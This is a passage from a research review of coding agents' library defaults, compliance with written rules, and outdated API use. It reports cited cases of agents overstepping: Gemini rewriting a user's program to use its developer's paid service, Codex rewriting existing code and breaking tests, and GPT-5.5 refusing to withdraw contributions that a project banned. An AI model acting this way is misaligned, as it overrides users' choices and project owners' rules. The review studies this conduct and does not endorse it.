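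A different company's agent often made different choices. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (March 2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. It collected 1,452 choices across 12 categories, most of them absent from the first survey. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, but in six of these it was writing custom code. In the seventh, log collection, it was Grafana.

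Two notable differences between Codex and Claude Code involved products that the agents' developers had bought. Codex recommended Statsig, OpenAI's service for switching features on and off, in 27% of replies in its category, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code recommended Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs, in 63% of replies in its category, compared with 13% for Codex.

Favouritism in training could explain this pattern, but Amplifying describes it as only a correlation, which could also reflect differences in documentation or training data. The Bun figures come from 30 replies per agent, and at least one of the prompts asked whether there was "something faster" than the current tool, which invites a model to suggest a replacement. The agents also differed over products that neither developer owns. For example, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers for running small programs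 on remote servers in 49% of replies, compared with 9% for Claude Code.

### Newer tools and more custom code

Claude Code preferred newer tools to established ones in several cases, including Zustand over Redux. The clearest case is its preference for Drizzle, from 2022, over Prisma, from 2019. Both are libraries that connect JavaScript programs to databases. The table combines results from the February and July surveys. The second column gives the number of choices in one starter project.

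| Model | Drizzle against Prisma | Custom code for caching | Custom code in all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 11 | 0% | 11% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 to 6 | 27% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 to 0 | 33% | 13.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Mixed | 46% | 20.5% |
| Fable 5 | 13 to 1 | 57% | 21.4% |

Ong and Vikati attribute the move to newer tools partly to more recent training data. This explanation is doubtful for the first three models, because Amplifying later reported the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all of them. Ong and Vikati also write that the three share a base training corpus and that their differences probably come from post-training. Opus 4.8, whose data run to January 2026, still chose Prisma for some prompts, so newer data did not always lead to a newer tool. The samples are also small, with 14 or 15 choices per model.

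The rise in custom code is based on far more replies, 810 for each model. One example is caching, which means storing results so that a program can reuse them. When asked to add caching to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a well-known storage system from 2009. Fable 5 wrote a small cache that kept results in the program's own memory, with a note that this suited a program running as a single process and that Redis could replace it later.

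The test conditions probably encouraged some of these custom solutions. In one reply, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase, a commercial service, needed an account that only a person could create. For about a third of its custom solutions, Fable 5 named a product that could replace them later. The agent might choose these services more often for a user who already had accounts with them.

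### Whether popularity explains the choices

Fable 5 mentioned Redis in 96% of its replies about caching but chose it in only 21%. It mentioned SendGrid, an established email service, in 55% of its replies about email but never chose it. Familiarity with a tool evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will pick it. Popularity might determine which tools a model considers, while the project and the model's post-training have more influence on which one it picks.

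Agreement between models does not prove a popularity effect either, because models can converge on an answer for reasons other than its frequency. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time, though it is far from the most common word in English. With software, models might converge because one tool is the best fit. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

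It is also unclear how often an unbiased model would choose the same library. An even split between the available libraries would be a poor standard because it assumes that they are equally suitable, and *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a future study, rejects it for that reason. The study will count agents as having a systematic preference if, for most decisions, one library receives more than half of the choices and the same library leads across two agents and two programming languages. Meeting this threshold would show that agents have consistent favourites, but not why.

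None of these studies compares tools that do a job equally well but differ in how many people use them, which would test popularity more directly. Such a test would also need usage figures from around the time the model's training data ended, because a tool such as Drizzle may be new but already common in recent projects. The case for a popularity effect is strongest for Python, which models keep choosing even for projects that suit other languages. But Python's share of their replies seems larger than its share of public code, so popularity is unlikely to be the only cause.

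## Whether coding agents obey written rules against their defaults

An agent's default does little harm if the agent drops it whenever it is given a written rule against it. In controlled 2026 tests of coding conventions, agents nearly always followed the written rule, even when it contradicted all the existing code. Compliance was much lower in public projects and for rules that applied many times in one session, but those failures often have causes other than a strong default. In some cases, the agent never opened the file that contained the rule.

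### Replacing the service in a user's code

Older evidence is more concerning. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied "provider bias", a model's tendency to favour services from particular companies. They got the idea when one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech-recognition program built on Dragonfly, an open-source tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service from Gemini's developer. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

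To find out how often this happens, the researchers wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application, such as cloud hosting and sending email. Most prompts included a Python program that already used a particular service. The model had to debug the program, translate it into Java, remove useless code, add tests or add a feature. Seven models, the newest from 2024, produced 571,057 usable replies.

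In 11,582 replies (2.0%), the model replaced the service with one from another provider. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacements were most common in debugging and translation, where models often restructure the whole program. When models added tests or features, the rate was only 0.3%. Some replacements in translation may have been unavoidable, because a Python library may have no Java version.

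These cases are not overrides, because the prompts did not tell the model to keep the service, though someone who asks for a bug fix presumably wants to keep it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested explicit instructions on 200 of the prompts, and aimed for half of those to be prompts that had already triggered a replacement. The table shows how often the seven models replaced the service.

| Added instruction | Average | Range across models |
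|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 25.3–38.6% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% | 35.8–51.3% |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% | 14.0–30.4% |
| Use this particular service | 10.0% | 3.3–15.4% |

The last two rows do measure disobedience. Naming the service prevented two-thirds of the replacements, but one reply in ten still contained a different service. The one-in-ten rate applies to prompts chosen to cause trouble. If naming the service worked equally well on the full set of prompts, the replacement rate would fall from 2.0% to about 0.7%.

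Popular defaults explain these replacements poorly. Google was the most common new provider, but it made up only 14.9% of the replacements. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the providers that models switched to and the ones they chose when writing new code. If models were replacing the user's service with their own default, the two sets of choices should look alike. The models' choices in new code also didn't closely follow popularity. Microsoft Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the programs that models wrote for cloud hosting. Many replacements may be a side effect of rewriting a program that needed only a small change.

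### A rule that contradicts the existing code

Those models answered in a single reply and are now old. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials with four recent coding agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. In the main experiments, each agent added a feature to a small web application for managing tasks. The researchers studied six choices, each between two conventions that passed the same tests.

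| Choice | Default of all four agents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | A number, 1 | A string, "1" |
| Field name | project_id | projectId |
| Shape of the reply | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper |
| Name of a true-or-false field | completed | is_completed |
| Missing record | Return an error on the spot | Pass the error to central code |
| Finding a label | Look it up in a table | Work through a chain of conditions |

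The agents chose the default in 359 of 360 trials when Zhu and colleagues removed all the similar code from the project. They copied the existing files equally often when all six used the other convention, so agents can abandon even a nearly unanimous default to match existing code.

This second result partly reflects obedience to an instruction, because the prompt told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, though it did not say what those conventions were. The agents mostly followed the files closest to their work. When the three files that handled tasks used the alternative and the three that handled projects did not, agents adding a task feature chose the alternative 96% of the time. When only the project files used it, they chose it 4% of the time.

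The format of the task ID shows how a written rule changes the outcome. The agent has to add an endpoint (an address where other programs send requests) that returns a single task. The database stores each task's ID as a number, and every existing endpoint returns it that way, as in `"id": 1`. The new endpoint could instead return it as text, as in `"id": "1"`. Both identify the same task, but a program that expects one may fail if it receives the other.

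With no guidance about the ID, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol returned a number in all 30 trials. Zhu and colleagues then tried a written rule, a line of example code, and both together. The rule was to use strings in the new endpoint, with a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. The example code converted the ID to a string, with no statement about priority. They repeated the experiment for the shape of the reply, again with all the existing code using the opposite convention. The table shows how many of 15 trials followed the guidance and passed the tests.

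| Guidance | ID, Sonnet 4.6 | ID, GPT-6 Sol | Reply shape, Sonnet 4.6 | Reply shape, GPT-6 Sol | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| Written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat an example as one more precedent to weigh against the others in the project, and that a rule explicitly marked as taking priority settles the conflict. This fits Sonnet's results, but GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, so agents evidently differ in how they interpret examples.

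The rule about IDs went against both the agents' default and the existing code, yet the agents followed it in 29 of 30 trials. If the chance of a string ID was 1% before the rule, raising it to 97% is a shift of about 8 on the log-odds scale. The shift of 3 used in the earlier examples would have raised it to only about 17%. A clear rule can evidently have a much stronger effect than those examples assumed.

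The rule also worked in the project's instruction file. In a separate experiment, agents succeeded in all 60 trials with the rule there and in all 60 with it in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues then tested the rule about reply shape in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents wrapped the data in none of 120 trials without the rule and in 118 of 120 with it, although one of the 118 failed a test for another reason.

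None of this tests a request for something rare. String IDs, names like projectId and wrapped replies are all common in public code, so the agents' training data surely included many examples of what the rules required. The defaults also may not reflect how common they are in public code. Zhu and colleagues point out that each one is the most direct way to write the feature. An agent may return a number simply because the database contains a number. Asking for a library with a hundredth of its rival's users would be a harder test, because the agent might have learned less about the library and run into more errors.

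### When the instruction file is out of date

Agents also follow rules that no longer describe the project. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file conflicted with the existing code. For example, the file might say to report progress with Python's `print` function when all the code used its logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. Each feature required four or five choices, drawn from 16 kinds.

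The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. In the rest, they followed neither. Each kind of choice appeared in both directions. For example, some files called for `print` where the code used logging, and others did the reverse. A general preference for one convention therefore cannot explain the 90%.

Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, though, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. The agent in the Hanabi case did the opposite, abandoning its instructions to get a program working.

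Xu and Wu attribute the result to agents receiving the instruction file as instructions but existing code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. With that sentence in place, neither agent rewrote existing code, and all 160 runs passed their tests.

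### The exceptions for money and configuration

Codex mostly followed the file for all 16 kinds of choice. Claude Code did so for 14, but it followed the file less than half the time for the other two, how to store money and how to handle configuration. A strong prior could cause this. For example, many programmers avoid storing money as ordinary decimal numbers because small rounding errors can accumulate, and a model may have learned the same preference from their code and advice.

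Each kind of choice appeared in 11 or 12 projects, and the file called for each option in five or six of them. If Claude Code always used its default method of storing money, it would match the file in about half of the projects and the code in the other half. A very strong prior would therefore produce a rate slightly below 50%.

An agent could also have a low rate because it tries to stay compatible with the existing code. If a program already stores prices in whole cents, a new function that expects dollars may give wrong totals. An agent trying to avoid such errors would follow the code in both directions, and it could follow the file well under half the time. Claude Code might also have chosen a third method that matched neither the file nor the code. Separate rates for the two directions would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and Wu combine both directions in the rate they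 report for each kind. Each rate also comes from only 22 to 24 choices, with two runs per project.

In a similar experiment, agents made no exception for money. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the standard on every disputed choice in all 39 trials, even when it called for worse practices, such as converting whole cents into decimal numbers that could introduce rounding errors. Claude Code's exceptions may therefore depend on the model or on details of Xu and Wu's projects.

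When Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents no written standard and only the existing code showed the better practice, agents adopted it in 33% of their choices. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents almost always copied a convention that all the existing code followed, but their prompt had told them to follow the code's conventions. The two studies tested different conventions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even a general instruction to match the project may help.

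### A rule that applies to every function

Compliance is lower when an agent has to follow the same unusual rule throughout a task. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which had no effect on the program. In the main baseline test, which had no instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With the rule in the file, between 60% and 68% of functions had the comment in the main comparisons.

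Compliance did not detectably change when the file grew from 25 to 500 lines, when the rule was moved within the file, or when a contradictory rule was added to a second file. It depended much more on the task. Compliance was 83% to 84% on two simple tasks that usually needed one function, but only 45% when the agent had to reorganise an existing page layout. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, though the pattern varied between tasks.

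This looks more like forgetting than a preference for a popular alternative. The agent had no strong reason to omit the comment, and often included it in some functions but not others. But long sessions do not always have this effect. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 16 rules at the start of a session and then up to 96 unrelated tasks, and it obeyed every rule throughout all seven trials.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, studied wording with a Python version of the same comment. They added the rule to real instruction files for 86 tasks from ten projects and ran each version three times. A session counted as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and the two open models ran in another agent, qwen-code.

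| Wording of the rule | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify" one without it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions require the same thing, and the agent's default is presumably the same for each, yet Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17% to 72%. A low rate therefore need not mean that the default was unusually strong. A direct instruction seems the safest choice for the Claude models. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence for each style, so they cannot say whether all conditions or prohibitions would do as badly.

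The comment is an extreme example of an uncommon request, because the agents never wrote it unless told to. In the better conditions, recent Claude models still added it most of the time. But the comment had no popular alternative, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would replace a rare library with a common one.

### Compliance in public projects

Controlled tests use rules that researchers wrote clearly and knew how to check, but Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied rules that developers write for their own projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 public projects and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Language models extracted the instructions and wrote small programs to check whether each commit followed them.

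Of 14,902 possible instructions, only 2,053 had both a usable check and at least one relevant commit. The average compliance rate for these was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. The other 8.3% had mixed results.

Rana's forbidden-word results were similarly split, but here the split is partly due to how few relevant commits many instructions had. Half of the instructions had three or fewer, and 540 had only one, which makes a mixed result impossible. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still had a rate of either 0% or 100%, so small numbers do not fully explain the split.

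The 37% figure is an unreliable measure of how often agents override their instructions. Voria and colleagues reviewed 94 of the checking programs by hand, and only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested the instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the file as a requirement. If a file said to use descriptive names "such as `user_count`", a faulty check might look for that exact name and fail every commit. The programs also examined whole files, so they could count violations that were there before the agent started.

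Other errors make compliance look too high. Many checks passed a commit if they found no violation, even when the instruction did not apply to it. Voria and colleagues filtered out most such cases by file type, but some probably remained. Agents may also have complied by accident. For example, an agent that always uses four-space indentation in Python will obey an instruction to do so without reading it. The study has no matching commits from the same projects without the instruction, so it cannot show how much difference the instruction made.

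Average compliance was 63.6% for instructions about implementation and 49.2% for those about testing. By agent, it was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, but the agents worked on different projects with different rules. Voria and colleagues did not sort the instructions by whether they opposed an agent's default, so none of the failures can be attributed to a default.

### Rules that the agent never read

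Some rules are in files that agents do not load automatically, such as a project's guide for contributors. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects, each with a policy on AI contributions. Some policies banned them, while others required the agent to disclose that it was an AI, run certain checks or leave a particular step to a person.

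The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unprompted runs (3.5%). They broke the policy in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had not opened the file. Nearly all of these violations therefore don't pass the first check for an override, because the model never saw the instruction.

Yang, He and Zhou tested whether agents had disregarded the rules or had not read them by copying the exact rule into AGENTS.md, which the agents' software loaded automatically. In another condition, they let the agent finish unprompted, then told it which rule it had broken and asked it to correct its work. The table shows the range of compliance rates across the four agents. The last column includes runs that had complied without a correction.

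| Rule | Unprompted | Rule in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not tested | 0–33% |

Three of the four agents did much better on disclosure once the rule was in AGENTS.md. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, rose from 37% to 77%, so many of its earlier failures were evidently due to not having the rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better, at 23% before and 20% after.

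The results for required checks are closer to an override. Even with the rule in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in only 2 of 26 runs. After a direct correction, it ran them in all 27 runs that needed one. The model was therefore able to comply, and it had almost certainly received the rule, because the software loads AGENTS.md automatically. But it usually submitted work without running the checks until a message pointed out that specific mistake.

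Agents disobeyed bans on AI contributions most persistently. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs in which it was corrected and asked to withdraw. The user had asked the agent to fix a problem, and the project's rule required it to abandon that task, so this conflict has little to do with popular code. Yang, He and Zhou suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and may never reward them for stopping. In the runs without a correction, it is also debatable whether a project's policy should take priority over the user's request.

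### How rarity could affect obedience

*Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scored them on 256 rules. Every model did worse on "against-prior" rules, which ask for something other than the model's usual behaviour. This agrees with Tang's results for unconventional requirements. Defaults therefore seem to reduce compliance somewhat, although against-prior rules may also be harder to carry out. No study described here measures how compliance changes as the requested option becomes rarer. *Harness-IF* comes closest, but it divides rules into two groups, so it cannot show whether requests for very rare options fail more often than requests for fairly uncommon ones.

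Mohammadi and colleagues tested names that no model had seen by changing some of the names in a task involving Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. With five new names, models used the right one 30% of the time, and with ten, only 18%. They often went back to the original name or mixed old and new names in one file. But the models had little except the task description to work from, so this tested what they could infer as well as what they would obey. When the prompt contained full rules and source code for four invented libraries, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of 12 requirements. Unfamiliarity alone is evidently not a serious obstacle when the model has the necessary information.

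A direct experiment would start with a job that several libraries do about equally well, such as making charts or sending web requests. The libraries should differ greatly in popularity, for example appearing in 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of relevant projects at the model's training cutoff. Researchers would first give the agent each library's documentation and a small task, and exclude any library it could not use. They would then run the main task many times without naming a library, to measure how often the agent chooses each one by default.

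In the main test, every prompt would contain the same short instruction, with only the library's name changed. Some would name the most popular library, to provide a baseline failure rate. Half of the runs should include an installation error or a failed test, because the Hanabi agent went back to the popular library only after an error.

Rare libraries may also be harder to use, even with documentation. To control for this, researchers could copy the popular library exactly, give the copy an unfamiliar name and ask the agent to use it. Both would work the same way, so an agent that switched back to the original would be responding to the familiar name rather than any difficulty with the code.

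Plotting the log-odds of an override against the log-odds of the default would then give a line whose slope estimates w, the weight the prior keeps once the instruction is present. A slope near zero would mean that popularity affects what agents choose for themselves but hardly affects whether they obey. The experiment would have to be large, because recent agents follow most clear rules. Distinguishing an override rate of 1% from one of 3% would take about 770 runs for each library, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. *Precedent or Intent?* used 15 runs for each combination of agent and condition, which was enough to show that agents usually follow rules but not to measure how often they break them.

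## Outdated software versions and the effect of supplying documentation

When a new version of a library replaces an old one, most of the existing text still describes the old version, so the new one is rare in the training data even if most programmers already use it. Models make more mistakes with recently changed software. In tests that name the version, however, many of these mistakes seem to come from knowing too little about the new version, and fewer from defaulting to the old one. Documentation can supply the missing knowledge, but agents do not always read it.

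### Why training data lag behind use

A training corpus contains text from many years, while programmers can switch tools in months. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages a year about a tool for ten years. Then a new version comes out, everyone switches to it at once, and people publish 1,000 pages about it in the following year. A model trained at that point learns from 10,000 pages about the old version and 1,000 about the new one, so only about 9% of the pages cover the version that everyone uses.

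At that pace, the new version would need ten years to catch up. The lag is shorter if people write more each year. With 20% annual growth throughout, the new version would have 19% of the text after one year and half of it after a little over three. Sharpening, however, makes the new version rarer in replies than in the text while it is still the minority. Squaring odds of 10 to 1 makes them 100 to 1, so a version with 9% of the text would appear in only about 1% of replies.

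In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 public files that list the libraries a project needs. For the three libraries they studied most closely, projects used versions from nearly the whole release history, and many relied on versions several years old. A model that always wrote for the newest release would fail these users, so a model has to write for whichever version the user names.

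### Outdated calls in older models

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models use deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers discourage and usually plan to remove. For example, the machine-learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. The researchers collected 145 pairs, each consisting of a deprecated function and its replacement, from eight Python libraries. They then found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each off just before the function call, and had six small open models and GPT-3.5 continue it.

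When a model used either the deprecated function or its replacement, it chose the deprecated one 25 to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 70 to 90% where the original programmer had used the deprecated function, and 9 to 18% where the programmer had used the replacement. The sample had about twice as much code written with the replacement, so an even mix would probably have given a higher overall rate.

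These results show the models' defaults, because the prompts did not ask for either function. A model that continues old code in the old style may be doing what the programmer wants. The 9 to 18% is harder to justify, because the code before the call came from a function that used the newer API.

Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the outdated calls that models write to deprecated calls in the training data and to the models' lack of information about deprecation when they write code. They tried two fixes, the first of which, ReplaceAPI, puts the new function's name into the output and has the model rewrite what follows, such as the function's inputs. It fixed more than 85% of the outdated calls in every open model. The second, InsertPrompt, adds a message telling the model to use the replacement, and it fixed between 25.7% and 97.2%, depending on the model. InsertPrompt's failures are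 closer to cases of training data overriding an instruction, although the smallest model had only 350 million parameters and may not have understood the message.

### When the prompt names the version

Later tests specify the software version and run the code the model writes. The first, *GitChameleon* (2024), had 116 Python problems. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them given ten attempts at each, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026).

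*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to 328 problems about 26 libraries. In one, the model has to make a chart with version 0.13.0 of seaborn. GPT-4o mini used the `bw` setting, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Most of the models had probably seen the tested versions, which date from 2014 to 2023, but the best models solved only 48 to 51% of the problems on the first attempt.

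Misra and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. In one, software searched the libraries' documentation and added the most relevant passages to the prompt. In the other, when a model failed, it was given the error from a test and tried again.

| Model | Version named | With documentation | After seeing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
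| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Some programs will have failed because of ordinary mistakes, so a 50% success rate does not mean that models ignored the version half the time. There was no matching set of problems without a version requirement, so the number of ordinary failures is unknown.

The documentation column probably understates how much good documentation helps, because the search found only about half of the relevant documents. The error column may overstate the models' ability. In the seaborn example, the error message named the correct settings, so similar messages in the tests that models saw would have revealed the answer.

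Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 from April 2026, on about 124,000 questions about PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall a function's parameters (the inputs it accepts). The table compares functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that maintainers had added, removed or changed.

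| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

These scores are much higher than those on GitChameleon 2.0, but the questions are easier, since most need only a name or a list of parameters rather than a working program.

Naming the version made little difference. For changed PyTorch functions, it altered the accuracy of three models by −0.1 to 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points when they could reason first. Describing the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across models. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation helps, but they had removed the function's name and parameters. The description mainly covered what the missing code should do, so this is a weak test of whether documentation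 can teach a model about a new version.

### Versions a model never saw and versions it saw too little of

A model may get a new version wrong because its training ended before the release, or because its training data included the new version but far more of the old one. Cipollone and colleagues separated these causes by comparing release dates with the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than the release of every version tested. They still did worse on changed functions than on unchanged ones, especially in newer releases. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, the gap grew from 5.6 points in the oldest release to 11.5 in the newest.

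For models whose cutoffs fell within the period, accuracy on changed functions declined by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Accuracy on unchanged functions stayed flat. Missing a release altogether therefore explains only part of the decline. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the rest to how little code for recent versions had accumulated by training time (corpus lag), although they did not measure the amount of code directly.

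It is less clear that models defaulted to the old version. When they chose the wrong function, they usually picked a different function from the requested version or invented one. Functions from the wrong version made up at most 1.2% of the answers from any GPT, Claude or Gemini model. This figure could miss some cases, because an old function that is still in the library counts as part of the requested version. Models confused versions more often when they listed a function's parameters from memory. Generally, 6 to 14% of those parameters belonged to a different version.

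*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) also hints that outdated calls explain only some failures. It scored programs once with deprecated calls forbidden and once with them allowed. The customised model that did best when they were forbidden passed 27% of tasks, and allowing them raised this to only 32%.

Models do not always favour the older version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 316 programming tasks with older and newer versions of the same libraries. The table shows how often a model's first program passed its tests.

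| Information in the prompt | Kimi-K2.5, older | Kimi-K2.5, newer | gpt-oss-120b, older | gpt-oss-120b, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 31.5% | 41.4% | 26.7% | 36.8% |
| Library name and version | 35.3% | 44.3% | 28.6% | 36.1% |
| Documentation | 35.6% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 38.0% |
| Library source code | 37.7% | 46.3% | 33.0% | 39.1% |

Both models did about 10 points worse with the older versions when given only the task. This is consistent with corpus lag, which predicts that models default to the version with the most training text, not necessarily the oldest. A "newer" version in this test may have been in wide use for years before the models' training ended. Some tasks may also be harder with an older library.

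Documentation helped only modestly, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's score on newer versions. Source code worked better in every column, perhaps because it shows exactly what a function accepts. In another of Le-Anh and colleagues' tests, a model without the source code passed a web address to a function as `base_url`, but the installed version expected `baseurl`, so the program crashed. With the source code in the prompt, the model used the right name.

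But many failures had no obvious connection to unfamiliar names. In one breakdown of 737 failed programs, 413 failed because a test found the wrong result, rather than because they crashed on something like a missing function. That number barely changed when documentation (424) or source code (420) was supplied.

### Whether agents read what they need

The best argument that supplying documentation solves the problem comes from practice with coding agents. Willison had expected these agents to push programmers towards old, well-documented technology. He says this was true a couple of years earlier, when models seemed much better at Python and JavaScript than at less common languages. He credits the change since then partly to newer models' ability to take in long documentation before they start, and partly to agents' ability to test their work and fill in the gaps. Some toolmakers, including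 Prisma and Supabase, now publish "skills", packaged instructions that explain to an agent how to use their product.

Mohammadi and colleagues' tests with invented libraries also support this view, since models used the libraries well when the prompt contained the rules and source code. In both cases, though, someone had made sure the agent got the information.

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a team preparing a new command-line tool for SharePoint Framework, which developers use to build add-ons for Microsoft's SharePoint. The tool was to replace a generator based on an older tool called Yeoman. When the team asked an agent to set up a project, the agent ignored the new tool and wrote the Yeoman command from memory. Even when the team explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old one.

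This looks more like a case where the model's training data contained little or nothing about the new version than one where a more popular option overrode a familiar one. The instruction evidently reached the agent, but it may have been ambiguous. Microsoft warns that a generic name for a new tool, such as a platform's name followed by "CLI" (command-line interface), can sound like a description of the old tool. The agent may also have been unable to comply, because the new tool had not yet shipped broadly and the prompt contained no documentation for it.

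Microsoft recommends giving agents the exact new command, stating that it replaces the old one, and telling them not to use the old one. This is sensible, but the article gives no success rates before or after the change.

Access to information is not enough if nothing prompts the agent to look it up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, each of which named a version, and the model never used it. The system message included an instruction to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. In Misra and colleagues' test, Claude Code had internet access and could run commands, yet it solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share as its underlying model alone.

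In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this reading directly. In their LibraryUseBench, an agent writes a program using one of 15 established libraries, with the library's source code and documentation in a local folder. They compared four prompts for GPT-5.6 Luna. The minimal prompt only instructed it to use the library and write little code, while the other three instructed it to read the documentation first and gave increasingly detailed advice.

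| Measure | Minimal | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the library | 23.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Read documentation or examples before writing | 13% | 88% | 87% | 100% |
| Used the library features in the expert solution | 55% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Tests passed | 85.9% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Cost per problem | $0.082 | $0.105 | $0.111 | $0.149 |

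The agent rarely avoided using the library. All of the libraries it did not open were well known, such as pandas, and 92% of the programs written without opening the library still imported it. Only about 2% of all runs under the minimal prompt neither opened nor imported it. Skipping the documentation also did not make the programs less likely to pass their tests, presumably because the model had already learned these libraries well. More detailed prompts mainly led the agent to use more of the library and write simpler programs, at almost twice the cost.

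The same habit would be riskier with a library that had changed since the model's training, a case this benchmark did not test. An agent that trusts its memory may not notice the change. Running the code will reveal a missing function, but a deprecated one that still works may produce no error.

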